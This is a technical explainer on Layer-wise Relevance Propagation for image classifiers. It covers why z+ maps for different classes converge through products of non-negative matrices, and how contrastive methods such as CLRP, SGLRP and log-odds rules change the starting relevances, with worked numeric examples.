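Σₖ Rₖ · Σᵢ qᵢₖ · log(qᵢₖ / Kᵢₖ)

The total is zero only if every neuron that has relevance divides its relevance in the reference fractions. For example, filter B's positive contributions are 3 and 1, so its reference fractions are 75% and 25%. Dividing its 4 units of relevance 3 to 1 adds nothing to the total, while dividing them evenly would add 0.58.

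Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conserving flow has zero relative entropy, provided that the reference values entering each neuron do not add up to zero. If the reference consists of the positive contributions, this flow is the z+ rule. If it consists of all the signed contributions, the flow is LRP-0, and a weighted mixture of positive and negative contributions gives the αβ rule. Signed references need an extended definition of relative entropy, because the ordinary formula can be negative when some fractions are negative. The extended definition compares absolute values and separately requires the signs to match.

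The theorem shows that these rules have the same form, obey the same conservation constraint, and differ only in the reference. The theorem holds for any network without loops, including those with skip connections. It also justifies the αβ rule's fallback to the z+ rule at neurons with only positive contributions, because without it the αβ rule violates the constraint.

Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the theorem does not establish which reference is right. Its minimum is always zero, because dividing the relevance in the reference proportions, starting at the output, matches the reference exactly and also conserves relevance. Almost any conserving flow would be optimal if it were used as its own reference. Sixt and Landgraf's complaint about unrestricted root points therefore largely applies here too, although the choice of reference is now explicit. The two theories have the same free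 choice, since setting ρᵢₖ = vᵢwᵢₖ turns the deep Taylor formula into the entropy formula.

One must also choose how to measure the distance. Suppose one input feeds two hidden neurons with contributions of 1 each, and these contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z+ rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron. The Sinkhorn rule compares the flow with the reference connection by connection, instead of comparing each neuron's proportions, and sends only 3.33 units through the first neuron because it balances both layers. Its drawback is that it can give different results for networks that compute the same function. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but the relevance sent through that neuron rises from 3.33 to 4.29 under the Sinkhorn rule, while it stays at 4 under the z+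 rule.

A relative entropy of zero is no evidence that a rule is faithful either. LRP-0 and the z+ rule each reach zero for their own reference, but LRP-0 did far worse than the z+ rule in Gibaru and Nyiri's faithfulness test on VGG-16.

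## Why do LRP maps for different classes look alike?

The z+ rule's maps for VGG-16's first and second choices ranked the pixels in practically the same order, even though two theories lead to the rule and it scored well in Gibaru and Nyiri's blurring test on that network. Gu and colleagues had already seen this similarity on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet (an older network with five convolutional layers). They used the bounded-input rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in every other weighted layer. For each ImageNet photograph, they made one map for each of the top three classes and a fourth for ten classes together. They drew the ten at random from the top 100 so that the starting relevance would be positive. All four maps looked almost identical.

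Gu and colleagues also got similar maps when they started LRP from neurons inside the network. For a photograph that VGG-16 had classified as "toyshop", they picked eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer. A contrastive variant of LRP linked these neurons to different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. When they covered the patch linked to a neuron, that neuron usually lost the most activation. Yet ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map for all eight. The layers above these neurons played no part in the maps, so they cannot have made the maps alike.

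Zhang, Lin and colleagues had encountered the problem two years earlier in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). Their method distributes relevance using the z+ rule, and on GoogLeNet its map for "elephant" also highlighted a zebra in the same picture.

### Masks and switches

Gu and colleagues attribute the similarity to the ReLU masks and pooling switches, which the forward pass fixes before a class is chosen. The masks record which neurons are active, and the switches record which neuron had the largest activation in each pooling block. Relevance can reach only active neurons and those selected by pooling, so the same neurons receive it whatever the class. They argue that this pattern determines what the map looks like, though the amount of relevance each neuron receives may differ slightly between classes.

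The masks and switches determine where relevance can go but not how much goes there, so they don't by themselves explain why the maps differ only slightly. Suppose the three-pixel network has a second class with the logit B − A = 4 − 2 = 2. Both classes have the same active neurons and the same pooling winners. Near the given image, the first logit equals 3x₁ − x₂ and the second equals 2x₂, so the second does not depend on pixel 1.

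| Rule | Map for 2A + B | Map for B − A |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (9, −1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| z+ | (7, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) |

Under LRP-0, the relevance moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2 when the class changes. Under the z+ rule, pixel 1 still gets 75% of the relevance for a class whose score doesn't depend on it. The masks and switches explain why pixel 3 gets no relevance in any of the four maps, but they are the same for both rules, so they can't explain why only the z+ maps stay alike. On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri also found that LRP-0's maps for two classes were less alike than the z+ maps.

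### A product of non-negative matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, reject the explanation by masks and switches and offer another. One can write the z+ rule for a layer as a matrix Z, in which column k lists the fractions that neuron k sends to each of its inputs:

Zᵢₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺

With r for the starting relevance and L for the number of layers, the whole map is

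R = Z₁Z₂ … Z_L r

Only r depends on the class. (The ReLUs and the pooling fit into the same product.) Every entry of every matrix is zero or positive, and long products of such matrices tend towards rank 1, which means that all the columns point in the same direction. One can then write the product as cγᵀ, where c and γ are fixed vectors, and

cγᵀr = c · (γᵀr)

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the map is c multiplied by that number for any r. A heatmap's colour scale removes this factor.

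The theorem of Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on. It has these conditions:

- The sizes of the matrices have an upper limit, and no matrix has a column of zeros.
- The matrices approach a limit (if they have several sizes, those of each size do).
- The limit has no column of zeros and no two columns that are orthogonal. Non-negative columns are orthogonal only when no input has a share in both.

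The product of the sequence then converges to a matrix of rank 1.

In the three-pixel network, filter A sends all its relevance to pixel 1, and filter B sends 75% to pixel 1 and 25% to pixel 2. Leaving out pixel 3, the two columns are therefore (1, 0) and (0.75, 0.25). If the layers above deliver non-negative relevance to A and B, the map for any class is a mixture of these columns, and pixel 1 gets between 75% and 100% of the relevance. The possible maps fill the cone between the two columns, drawn as vectors. Adding a layer on top replaces the columns with mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the old cone, so the cone can only stay the same or shrink.

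The proof makes this precise by tracking the smallest cosine between any two columns of the matrix product. Suppose the columns of the product so far are scaled to length 1 and written m₁, m₂, and so on, and s is the smallest cosine between any two of them. After one more layer, any two columns have the form Σᵢ uᵢmᵢ and Σⱼ vⱼmⱼ, with non-negative weights u and v. Their dot product is at least s · Σᵢuᵢ · Σⱼvⱼ, because every pair of old columns has a cosine of at least s. Their lengths are at most Σᵢuᵢ and Σⱼvⱼ, by the triangle inequality. Their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths, is therefore at least s. So the smallest cosine never falls, and since it cannot exceed 1, it converges. Sixt and colleagues then show that the limit is 1 unless the limit matrix has one of the forms that the theorem excludes, because with a limit below 1 the cosine would have to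 keep growing by a constant factor, which is a contradiction.

A 2 × 2 example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each sends 75% of its relevance to the input directly below it and 25% to the other, so the columns of each layer's matrix are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). One class starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and the other class starts with all of it on the second.

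| Layers | First class | Second class | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) | 0.88 |
| 4 | (0.531, 0.469) | (0.469, 0.531) | 0.99 |
| 8 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.99997 |

Each layer halves the difference between the classes. After 16 layers, a "zebra" logit of 12 and an "elephant" logit of 11 would give maps of about (6, 6) and (5.5, 5.5). Because the rule conserves relevance, each map still sums to its class's logit, so the two maps differ almost only in scale.

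Zhang and colleagues' description of the z+ rule helps explain why the maps look alike. They treat a neuron's relevance as the probability that a random walker passes through it. The walker starts at the class neuron and at each step moves to one of the current neuron's inputs, with a probability equal to that input's share. Two walkers that start at "zebra" and "elephant" soon reach the same neurons, and after enough steps their positions depend very little on where they started.

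### From the theorem to a real network

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but VGG-16 has only 16 weighted layers. To see how much this difference matters, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, treating each filter as if it covered a single position. When the entries were non-negative, the columns approached a common direction exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, their directions were indistinguishable at the computer's numerical precision. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the convergence only slightly.

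Convolutions are a more serious gap. Two neurons far apart on a feature map share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal, a case the theorem excludes. Sixt and colleagues say that for 1 × 1 filters, convergence happens separately at each position, and that for overlapping 3 × 3 filters it spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect z+ maps to become alike, but how alike they will be on a particular convolutional network has to be measured.

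In one example, they used VGG-16 to compute z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of a cat and a dog. They scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures its absolute size, was 0.000371, too small for a viewer to see.

They then compared many methods on 200 validation images. For each image they made one map for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen logit, and compared the two patch by patch with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge, including the z+ rule, scored very close to 1. The others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. A random class out of 1,000 usually has nothing to do with the picture, so its map should differ from the correct class's map, and a score near 1 counts strongly against a method.

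It is less clear that a low score is good. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that, for maps whose patches are not negatively correlated on average, expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated, and random noise is enough to make them so. They were criticising tests that randomise a network's weights, but the result applies equally here. LRP-0's noise may account for some of the gap between LRP-0 and the z+ rule in the random-logit test.

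The third measurement uses cosine similarity instead of SSIM and needs no classes. Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance of an upper layer with a random vector, propagated it down by the usual rules, repeated this with a second random vector, and computed the cosine similarity between the two results at every layer below. If the product of the matrices has rank 1, the two results are parallel. This test avoids computing the product and checking its rank directly, which would require a very large matrix. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, using five random vectors for each of 200 images.

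All the methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT converged, reaching cosines of at least 0.99, although an αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The z+ rule was among the fastest to converge. Its median cosine was within a millionth of 1 even on the six-layer network, so the problem is not limited to very deep networks.

In the convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the cosine separately at each position of the feature map. A value of 1 therefore means that the relevance at that position is split among the channels in the same proportions for every class, though its total can still vary. This helps explain why a composite that uses LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutions starts to converge only at the convolutions. On VGG-16, relevance from the fully connected layers could still brighten or dim coarse regions of the map, but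 it could not change the details within them. That fits Pahde and colleagues' finding that a composite restored much of the dependence on class. A composite can help less on ResNet-50, because average pooling passes the same signal to every position of a 7 × 7 grid, and a few 3 × 3 filters connect almost all of those positions. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite's maps for this network still converged across the whole image.

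### What negative contributions do

A layer with negative shares can undo the mixing that a non-negative layer causes. In the 2 × 2 example, put a layer with the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) on top of one with (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). Both conserve relevance. The first class now gets

1.5 · (0.75, 0.25) − 0.5 · (0.25, 0.75) = (1, 0)

and the second gets (0, 1), so the two maps are as different as they were at the start. Subtraction lets a map leave the cone. LRP-0 keeps all the negative contributions, and since it equals Gradient×Input, its matrices are in effect those of the gradient, which does not converge in this way.

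DeepLIFT gives the best evidence that the signs are responsible. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight turns negative relevance in one layer into positive relevance in the layer below, and vice versa, so the two keep mixing. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this exchange, in which positive relevance passes only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative weights. Each chain is then a product of matrices whose entries all share one sign, and the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. This version converged, as the theory predicts.

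Including some negative contributions is not enough to keep the maps for different classes from converging. The popular α2β1 rule subtracts the inhibiting inputs' share, yet its maps also converged because the positive part outweighs the negative. With α = 5 and β = 4, the maps retained more class-specific information on VGG-16 but were noisier, and on ResNet-50 they still converged considerably. LRP-0 avoids this convergence completely but is the noisiest of the common rules. Discarding negative contributions suppresses both noise and differences between classes, so a cleaner z+ map does not necessarily show better evidence for a class.

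Some other saliency methods show the same pattern. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) found that methods which add up only the positive gradients within a layer can lose their sensitivity to the class. Grad-CAM, which averages gradients of both signs, remained sensitive to the class, but a variant that used only positive gradients did not.

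### Similarity that has other causes

A method can avoid rank-1 convergence without being class-discriminative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues' LRP-0 maps for a dog and a cat highlighted the same areas, and in Gibaru and Nyiri's test the correlation between LRP-0's maps for two classes was still 0.76. Some of this similarity may be correct. Binder and colleagues point out that if the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, such as one on the smooth surface of a lake, no classifier built on them can respond to it either. They also argue that strongly activated features tend to dominate the output whatever the layers above them. Faithful maps for two classes should therefore share their empty areas and many of their bright ones, but they should still differ by more than 0.000371.

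Grad-CAM's maps for different classes can also overlap, although it passes nothing back through the convolutional layers. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for a network's top two classes, using correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They found no evidence that Grad-CAM's typical overlap was below half on VGG-19 or ResNet-50. On DenseNet-201, it was significantly below half at the last convolutional layer but not at the normalisation layer that follows. The top two classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, so a low overlap is harder to achieve than with a random class, and a large overlap may partly reflect evidence that the classes share.

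*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes a third explanation. On this account, rules that filter out negative terms add up the weights of neurons the image activates. Those weights point roughly towards the image, so their sum resembles it, whichever class is being explained. The paper proves this for a network with one large hidden layer of random weights. On a trained VGG-16, the resemblance is weaker and consists mostly of the object's edges. This explanation has the advantage of covering Guided Backpropagation, which also gives similar maps for different classes but is not a product of non-negative matrices.

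Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment against the rank-1 account. They set most of the weights in the top layers to zero, keeping, for example, 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer. The maps changed markedly, although on their reading of the theory no change to the top layers should affect them. This refutes only the claim that convergence is complete. In the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, 0.25% is about 63 of 25,088 inputs, so relevance would enter the convolutions at a few scattered points, and Sixt and colleagues had already said that convergence there is partly local. Another result from Zheng and colleagues fits the rank-1 account well. They passed relevance down from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, then from only the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two maps differed when the starting layer was low, but the difference shrank to nothing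 as the starting layer moved up.

### Why few people noticed

Most photographs in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain one kind of labelled object. A map that outlines the most prominent object looks right for the correct class, and people usually don't check the map for a class that isn't there. The pointing game can miss the problem too, because a map that never changes with the class can still peak inside the only bounding box. Sixt and colleagues add that people can easily blame the network when a map looks unreasonable. In some applications, a map that doesn't change with the class may do little harm. They mention brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and the whole brain is affected, so the image contains no competing evidence.

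The affected rule, z+, was also a recommended one. Montavon and colleagues reported in their 2018 overview that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet but that z+ was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. A map that hardly responds to the layers above would be expected to be stable.

The problem is easiest to see in images that contain several classes. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) joined four confidently classified photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and measured how much of the positive relevance for each class fell on the photograph of that class. A map that was the same for every class could not score well on all four. LRP could beat every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the results also depended on the network's architecture.

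Several researchers noticed the fault before 2020, but they mostly looked for remedies instead of the cause. For example, Gu and colleagues proposed contrastive LRP (CLRP), and Iwana and colleagues proposed SGLRP. Both methods subtract relevance for the other classes.

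## What changes when propagation starts from the gradient of softmax?

CLRP and SGLRP keep the backward pass as it is and change only the starting relevances. Both put negative values on the other classes, so pixels that support those classes lose relevance. With N classes, the starting relevances are:

| Method | Target class t | Each other class n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | zₜ | 0 | zₜ |
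| CLRP | zₜ | −zₜ/(N − 1) | 0 |
| SGLRP | pₜ(1 − pₜ) | −pₜpₙ | 0 |

### Equal penalties

LRP's maps for different classes are nearly identical. Gu and colleagues noticed that pixels on prominent edges get high relevance whatever the class, but the pixels that distinguish a class get more relevance in its own map than in the maps for other classes. Their method, CLRP, therefore subtracts one map from another, which should expose the distinguishing pixels. To explain "zebra", CLRP groups all the other outputs into an artificial class, "non-zebra". It spreads the zebra's logit evenly over those outputs, runs LRP a second time, and subtracts the second map from the first.

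Both passes start with the same total relevance, and LRP conserves it, so the two maps need no rescaling before the subtraction. Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid rescaling because it depends on the map's maximum, which may come from a single noisy pixel. For a given image, the z+ rule is linear in the starting relevances, so a single pass that starts with zₜ on the target and −zₜ/(N − 1) on every other class gives the same map as subtracting the two maps.

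They also propose a version that needs no other classes. It builds the opposite concept by reversing the sign of every weight into the target neuron. If a neuron has a relevance of 2 and its inputs contribute 3 and −1, the z+ rule gives the 2 to the first input. With the weights reversed, it gives the 2 to the second, and the difference between the two results is (2, −2). They used this version to link single hidden neurons to different toys in the "toyshop" photograph, because the other neurons in a hidden layer do not add up to an opposite of the one being explained.

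CLRP's equal penalties are a weakness in the earlier example of a photograph with a logit of 12 for "zebra" and 11 for "African elephant". CLRP starts with 12 on the zebra and −0.012 on each of the other 999 classes. The elephant is in the picture and is the only serious competitor, but it gets the same penalty as a class that has nothing to do with the photograph.

### The derivative of a probability

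Iwana and colleagues let the network's own probabilities set the penalties. They start from the derivative of the target's probability with respect to every logit. Writing S for the sum of exp(zᵢ) over all classes, softmax gives pₜ = exp(zₜ)/S. The target's own logit appears in both the numerator and S, so the quotient rule gives

∂pₜ/∂zₜ = [exp(zₜ) · S − exp(zₜ) · exp(zₜ)] / S² = pₜ − pₜ² = pₜ(1 − pₜ)

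The logit of another class n appears only in S:

∂pₜ/∂zₙ = −exp(zₜ) · exp(zₙ) / S² = −pₜpₙ

The probabilities of the other classes sum to 1 − pₜ, so their penalties sum to −pₜ(1 − pₜ), which cancels the target's value. The values must sum to zero because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

For the photograph with the zebra and the elephant, SGLRP starts with 0.197 on the zebra, −0.197 on the elephant and almost nothing on the other 998 classes.

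Iwana and colleagues propagate relevance with the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where they use the bounded-input rule. At the pixels, both CLRP and SGLRP replace negative relevance with zero. Iwana and colleagues then divide the map by its largest value for display.

### A zebra, an elephant and some grass

Suppose the last hidden layer has three features, "stripes", "trunk" and "grass", each with an activation of 1, and the network has three classes:

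- zebra = 3 · stripes + grass = 4
- elephant = 2 · trunk + grass = 3
- fish = grass = 1

Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. To explain "zebra", the three methods divide each class's starting relevance among the features that support it.

LRP starts with a relevance of 4 at the zebra output. Stripes contribute three quarters of the zebra logit and grass contributes one quarter, so stripes receive a relevance of 3 and grass receives 1.

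CLRP starts with 4 for the zebra and −2 each for the elephant and the fish. The zebra's 4 divides as before. The elephant's −2 splits into −1.33 for the trunk and −0.67 for the grass. The fish's −2 goes entirely to the grass, which ends up with 1 − 0.67 − 2 = −1.67.

SGLRP starts with 0.208, −0.183 and −0.025. The stripes get 0.156, the trunk gets −0.122, and the grass gets 0.052 − 0.061 − 0.025 = −0.034.

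| | Stripes | Trunk | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| CLRP | 3 | −1.33 | −1.67 | 0 |
| SGLRP | 0.156 | −0.122 | −0.034 | 0 |
| Zebra's probability without the feature | 10.7% | 90.9% | 70.5% | |

These results can be judged against the last row, which shows how removing each feature changes the zebra's probability. Removing the stripes makes the zebra much less probable, and removing the trunk makes it more probable. Removing the grass has no effect, because the grass adds 1 to every logit. CLRP nevertheless gives the grass the most negative relevance, mainly because half the penalty goes through the fish class, which is implausible for this picture and has grass as its only feature. SGLRP penalises the trunk most, but it still gives the grass a small negative value instead of zero.

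Iwana and colleagues make similar points with two toy networks. In the first, LRP ranks a hidden neuron as the most relevant even though it contributes strongly to two outputs and so does not help distinguish them. In the second, equal penalties from two competing classes cancel all the relevance of the neuron that mattered most to the target, and the map highlights the wrong pixel.

Negative values are set to zero at the pixels. If they were set to zero at the features instead, and the results divided by the maximum, CLRP and SGLRP would both give (1, 0, 0). But a pixel can receive relevance from several features, so a penalty on something irrelevant can erase part of the target. Suppose one pixel, where a leg shows through the grass, receives 40% of the stripes' relevance and 60% of the grass's, and a second pixel, on the flank, receives the other 60% of the stripes' relevance. LRP makes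 the two equally bright. CLRP gives them 0.2 and 1.8, so the leg has only 11% of the flank's brightness. SGLRP gives them 0.042 and 0.094, so the leg has 45%.

### Which rivals get subtracted

CLRP and SGLRP are easier to compare if one separates the class weights from the overall scale. Let Mₙ be the ordinary z+ map for class n, scaled so that its pixels add up to 1. Because the pass is linear in the starting relevances, and before the cut at zero,

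CLRP = zₜ · (Mₜ − the plain average of Mₙ over the other classes)

SGLRP = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · (Mₜ − Σ uₙMₙ), with uₙ = pₙ/(1 − pₜ)

The weight uₙ is the probability that class n would have if the target were not among the options. In the example, it is 0.881 for the elephant and 0.119 for the fish, whereas CLRP gives each 0.5. The factor in front scales every pixel equally, so dividing by the maximum removes it if it is positive. SGLRP's factor is always positive, but CLRP's is the logit. If a class has a negative logit, the whole map changes sign, and the cut at zero then keeps the pixels that counted against the class.

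With two classes, the other class has a weight of 1 under both methods, so their displayed maps are identical when the logit is positive. The methods differ more as the number of classes grows. If a competing class has a logit 5 below the strongest competitor's, its softmax weight is less than 1% of the strongest competitor's. In a network with 1,000 classes, SGLRP therefore often subtracts the maps of only a few competitors.

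If the target is "Persian cat" and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to "Siamese cat", SGLRP subtracts the relevance that the two breeds share, which may include most of the cat. The remaining relevance relates to why the network preferred one breed to the other, and may not show where the cat is. A dog elsewhere in the picture, to which the network gives little probability, gets no separate penalty. Whether it disappears depends on whether the Siamese map gives it as much relevance as the Persian map does.

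Zhang and colleagues, who tuned LRP with an evolutionary algorithm, still weight all classes equally. They subtract the average map of all the classes from each class's map to separate "french loaf" from "wine bottle" in one picture. Unlike CLRP and SGLRP, they keep the negative values, so the bread appears in the "wine bottle" map as evidence against that class.

### The log-odds

The class weights in SGLRP also come from a quantity with a clearer meaning than the derivative of a probability. The log-odds of class t is

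ln(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) = zₜ − ln Σ exp(zₙ), with the sum over the classes other than t

The log-odds of the target class t, log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)), are zero when its probability is 50% and have no upper or lower limit. Their derivative is 1 with respect to the target's logit and −exp(zₙ)/Σ exp(zₖ) = −uₙ with respect to the logit of any other class n, where the sum runs over all classes k other than t. SGLRP's starting relevances are this gradient multiplied by the positive factor pₜ(1 − pₜ). In the example, the gradient is (1, −0.881, −0.119).

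The factor does no harm to a single normalised map, but it distorts comparisons between images. It is largest at a probability of 50% and approaches zero at both ends, so a class with a probability of 90% and one with 10% both start with 0.09. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019), which penalises relevance while training networks to classify tumours from mass spectra, generally advises using logits instead of softmax scores, because training would otherwise penalise samples with a probability near 50% more heavily than those near 0% or 100%. Rounding also causes a problem, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds pₜ to exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 17. The target then starts with zero relevance, while the other classes keep their tiny penalties. Starting from the gradient of the log-odds avoids this.

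Samek and colleagues use LRP to explain the log-odds by rewriting it as a small network on top of the classifier. The first layer subtracts each other class's logit from the target's, zₜ − zₙ, and the second combines these differences with a soft minimum, a smooth function that depends mostly on the smallest one. The zebra's logit exceeds the elephant's by 1 and the fish's by 3, so the soft minimum is −ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.87, which is the log-odds of the zebra's probability, 0.705. In Samek and colleagues' example, a photograph with a car and a locomotive, an LRP map of the "passenger car" logit gives both vehicles positive relevance. In the map of the log-odds, the locomotive's relevance is negative.

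*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* gives the propagation rule for this network. With its small stabilising constants left out, the rule has two steps:

1. Give the lead over each rival a relevance of uₙ(zₜ − zₙ). In the example, these are 0.881 × 1 = 0.881 for the elephant and 0.119 × 3 = 0.358 for the fish.
2. Divide each lead's relevance among the features in proportion to what they contribute to the lead. The lead over the elephant is 3 from the stripes, −2 from the trunk and 0 from the grass, since the grass adds 1 to both logits. The lead over the fish comes entirely from the stripes.

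The result is (3, −1.76, 0). The grass gets zero because its contributions cancel when they are subtracted before the division. SGLRP divides first, so it subtracts the grass's shares of the logits instead. These do not cancel, because grass makes up a quarter of the zebra's logit, a third of the elephant's and all of the fish's.

The log-odds rule also assigns positive relevance to features that lower a rival class's logit. Suppose the picture has a watermark that lowers the elephant's logit by 1 and affects no other class. The watermark makes the zebra more probable, and the log-odds rule gives it a relevance of 0.73. SGLRP subtracts evidence for rival classes, but it gives the watermark no relevance because the z+ rule ignores negative weights. *Faster ISNet* explains the log-odds partly to catch background features that help one class only by suppressing the others.

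### The missing logit

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), reached the same class weights by another route. They start from a linear classifier and increase one feature's weight by the same amount for every class. All the logits rise together, so no probability changes on any image, but that feature's share of every logit grows. An explanation of the classification, they argue, should not be open to this kind of manipulation. Subtracting the other classes prevents it, if their weights add up to 1. They compare three sets of weights:

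- Mean contrast weights all the other classes equally, which gives (3, −1, 0) in the example.
- Max contrast subtracts only the strongest rival, which gives (3, −2, 0).
- Weighted contrast uses uₙ, which gives (3, −1.76, 0).

They prefer the last because the mean gives a serious rival the same weight as any other class, while the maximum leaves out all rivals but one. They cite CLRP as an example of mean contrast, but Gu and colleagues' formula spreads the target's logit over the other classes instead of using those classes' own logits. As a result, the grass gets −1.67 instead of 0.

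Weighted contrast and the log-odds rule give the same values for the features, because both multiply each activation by the target's weight minus the weighted average of the other classes' weights. Wang and Wang prove that for gradient methods, including Gradient×Input, weighted contrast differs from explaining the probability directly only by the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ). Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, derive the same proportionality for a variant of Grad-CAM.

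SGLRP has these class weights but applies them to something else. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by its input, and the inputs of the softmax function are the logits. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) works this out for softmax layers inside language models. Applied to a classifier's probability, it gives these starting relevances:

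pₜ(1 − pₜ) · zₜ on the target and −pₜpₙ · zₙ on each other class

SGLRP does not multiply the softmax gradient by the logits. In the example, doing so changes the starting values from (0.208, −0.183, −0.025) to (0.831, −0.549, −0.025) and the map from (0.156, −0.122, −0.034) to (0.623, −0.366, 0). The map with logits equals the weighted contrast map times 0.208. Weighted contrast subtracts the rival classes' full LRP maps, each of which sums to its class's logit, while SGLRP first scales every map to the same total.

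SGLRP therefore fails Wang and Wang's check. If grass counts 2 instead of 1 for every class, the logits become 5, 4 and 2. The probabilities, and so the classification, stay the same, but SGLRP's map changes to (0.125, −0.092, −0.033). The change is small here, and normalisation removes some of it. Wang and Wang call SGLRP's use of the softmax gradient only as a starting point "insufficiently justified".

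There is an argument for leaving the logits out when the z+ rule follows, although Iwana and colleagues do not make it. Suppose a rival class's logit is −2. The derivative of the target's probability with respect to that logit is negative, so multiplying the two makes the rival's starting relevance positive. LRP-0 would correct this, because it then divides by the same negative logit. The z+ rule divides by the positive contributions alone, so features that support the rival would count as evidence for the target. SGLRP's starting relevances have the right sign whatever the logits are. It might be better to include the logits and use LRP-0 in the last layer, as most composites do. That gives exactly the weighted contrast at the last hidden layer, and the layers below can use a less noisy rule.

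### A map that adds up to zero

It follows from the formulas that an SGLRP map adds up to zero, because the starting relevances add up to zero and conservation carries that total down to the pixels. The map therefore doesn't divide up a score, whereas an LRP map of a logit of 4 adds up to 4. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) describes SGLRP as a method that propagates "the relevance of the output probability" to the image, as do Iwana and colleagues. This description is easily misread as meaning that the map for a probability of 0.705 adds up to 0.705.

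Iwana and colleagues present the balance as an advantage because it keeps the many other classes from outweighing the target. But it also means that an image whose only object is a zebra must receive as much negative relevance as positive, and the negative relevance from the other classes then falls on the zebra or its surroundings.

The positive part that remains after the cut does not measure the strength of the evidence either. In the example, the features' positive relevance is 0.156, three quarters of the 0.208 the zebra started with, and the rest cancelled in the grass. How much remains depends on the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) and on how much the target's map overlaps with those of its rivals, but dividing by the maximum removes even that information. An SGLRP map for "fish" would show the grass at full brightness, although the network gives the fish a probability of only 3.5%.

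Including the logits would not make the map divide up the probability either, since the map (0.623, −0.366, 0) sums to 0.257. The log-odds rule comes closer to its target, but its total of 1.24 still exceeds the log-odds of 0.87. The excess grows as the remaining probability is spread more evenly over the rival classes, and it would be zero if there were only one rival.

### What is left after the subtraction

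The zero total has a further consequence when combined with rank-1 convergence, the tendency of a long chain of z+ matrices to give the same map, up to scale, for every class. The argument below is derived from these two results, and Sixt and colleagues did not test SGLRP.

Let C be the product of all the z+ matrices, so that the map is Cr for starting relevances r. Column n of C is the map for class n with a starting relevance of 1, which is Mₙ. If the product has converged completely, all the columns point in the same direction. By conservation they also have the same total, so they are identical. Calling this shared column c,

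Cr = c · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) = c · 0 = 0

At full convergence, CLRP and SGLRP maps would therefore vanish. On a real network, convergence is incomplete, so they show the small differences that remain between the classes' maps. Dividing by the maximum scales these differences up to full brightness.

The earlier chain of two-neuron layers, in which each layer halves the difference between the classes, shows how much this can enlarge a map. If propagation starts with 0.197 and −0.197, the map is (0.098, −0.098) after one layer, (0.0008, −0.0008) after eight, and (0.000003, −0.000003) after 16. Cutting the negative value and dividing the rest by the maximum turns each of these maps into (1, 0), so a viewer can't tell whether the classes' maps differed greatly or hardly at all.

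Sixt and colleagues write CLRP slightly differently from Gu and colleagues, dividing each map by its sum before the subtraction. They compare its results to the tiny difference between their own maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They argue that such a subtraction makes the map more sensitive to the class but does not resolve the convergence itself.

A small remainder can still be informative. In the two-neuron chain it always points to the correct neuron, and subtracting a large common background is a normal way to reveal a weak signal. But the lower layers shrink some differences faster than others. After enough layers, the remainder consists mostly of whichever difference shrinks most slowly, which may not be the one that belongs to the target.

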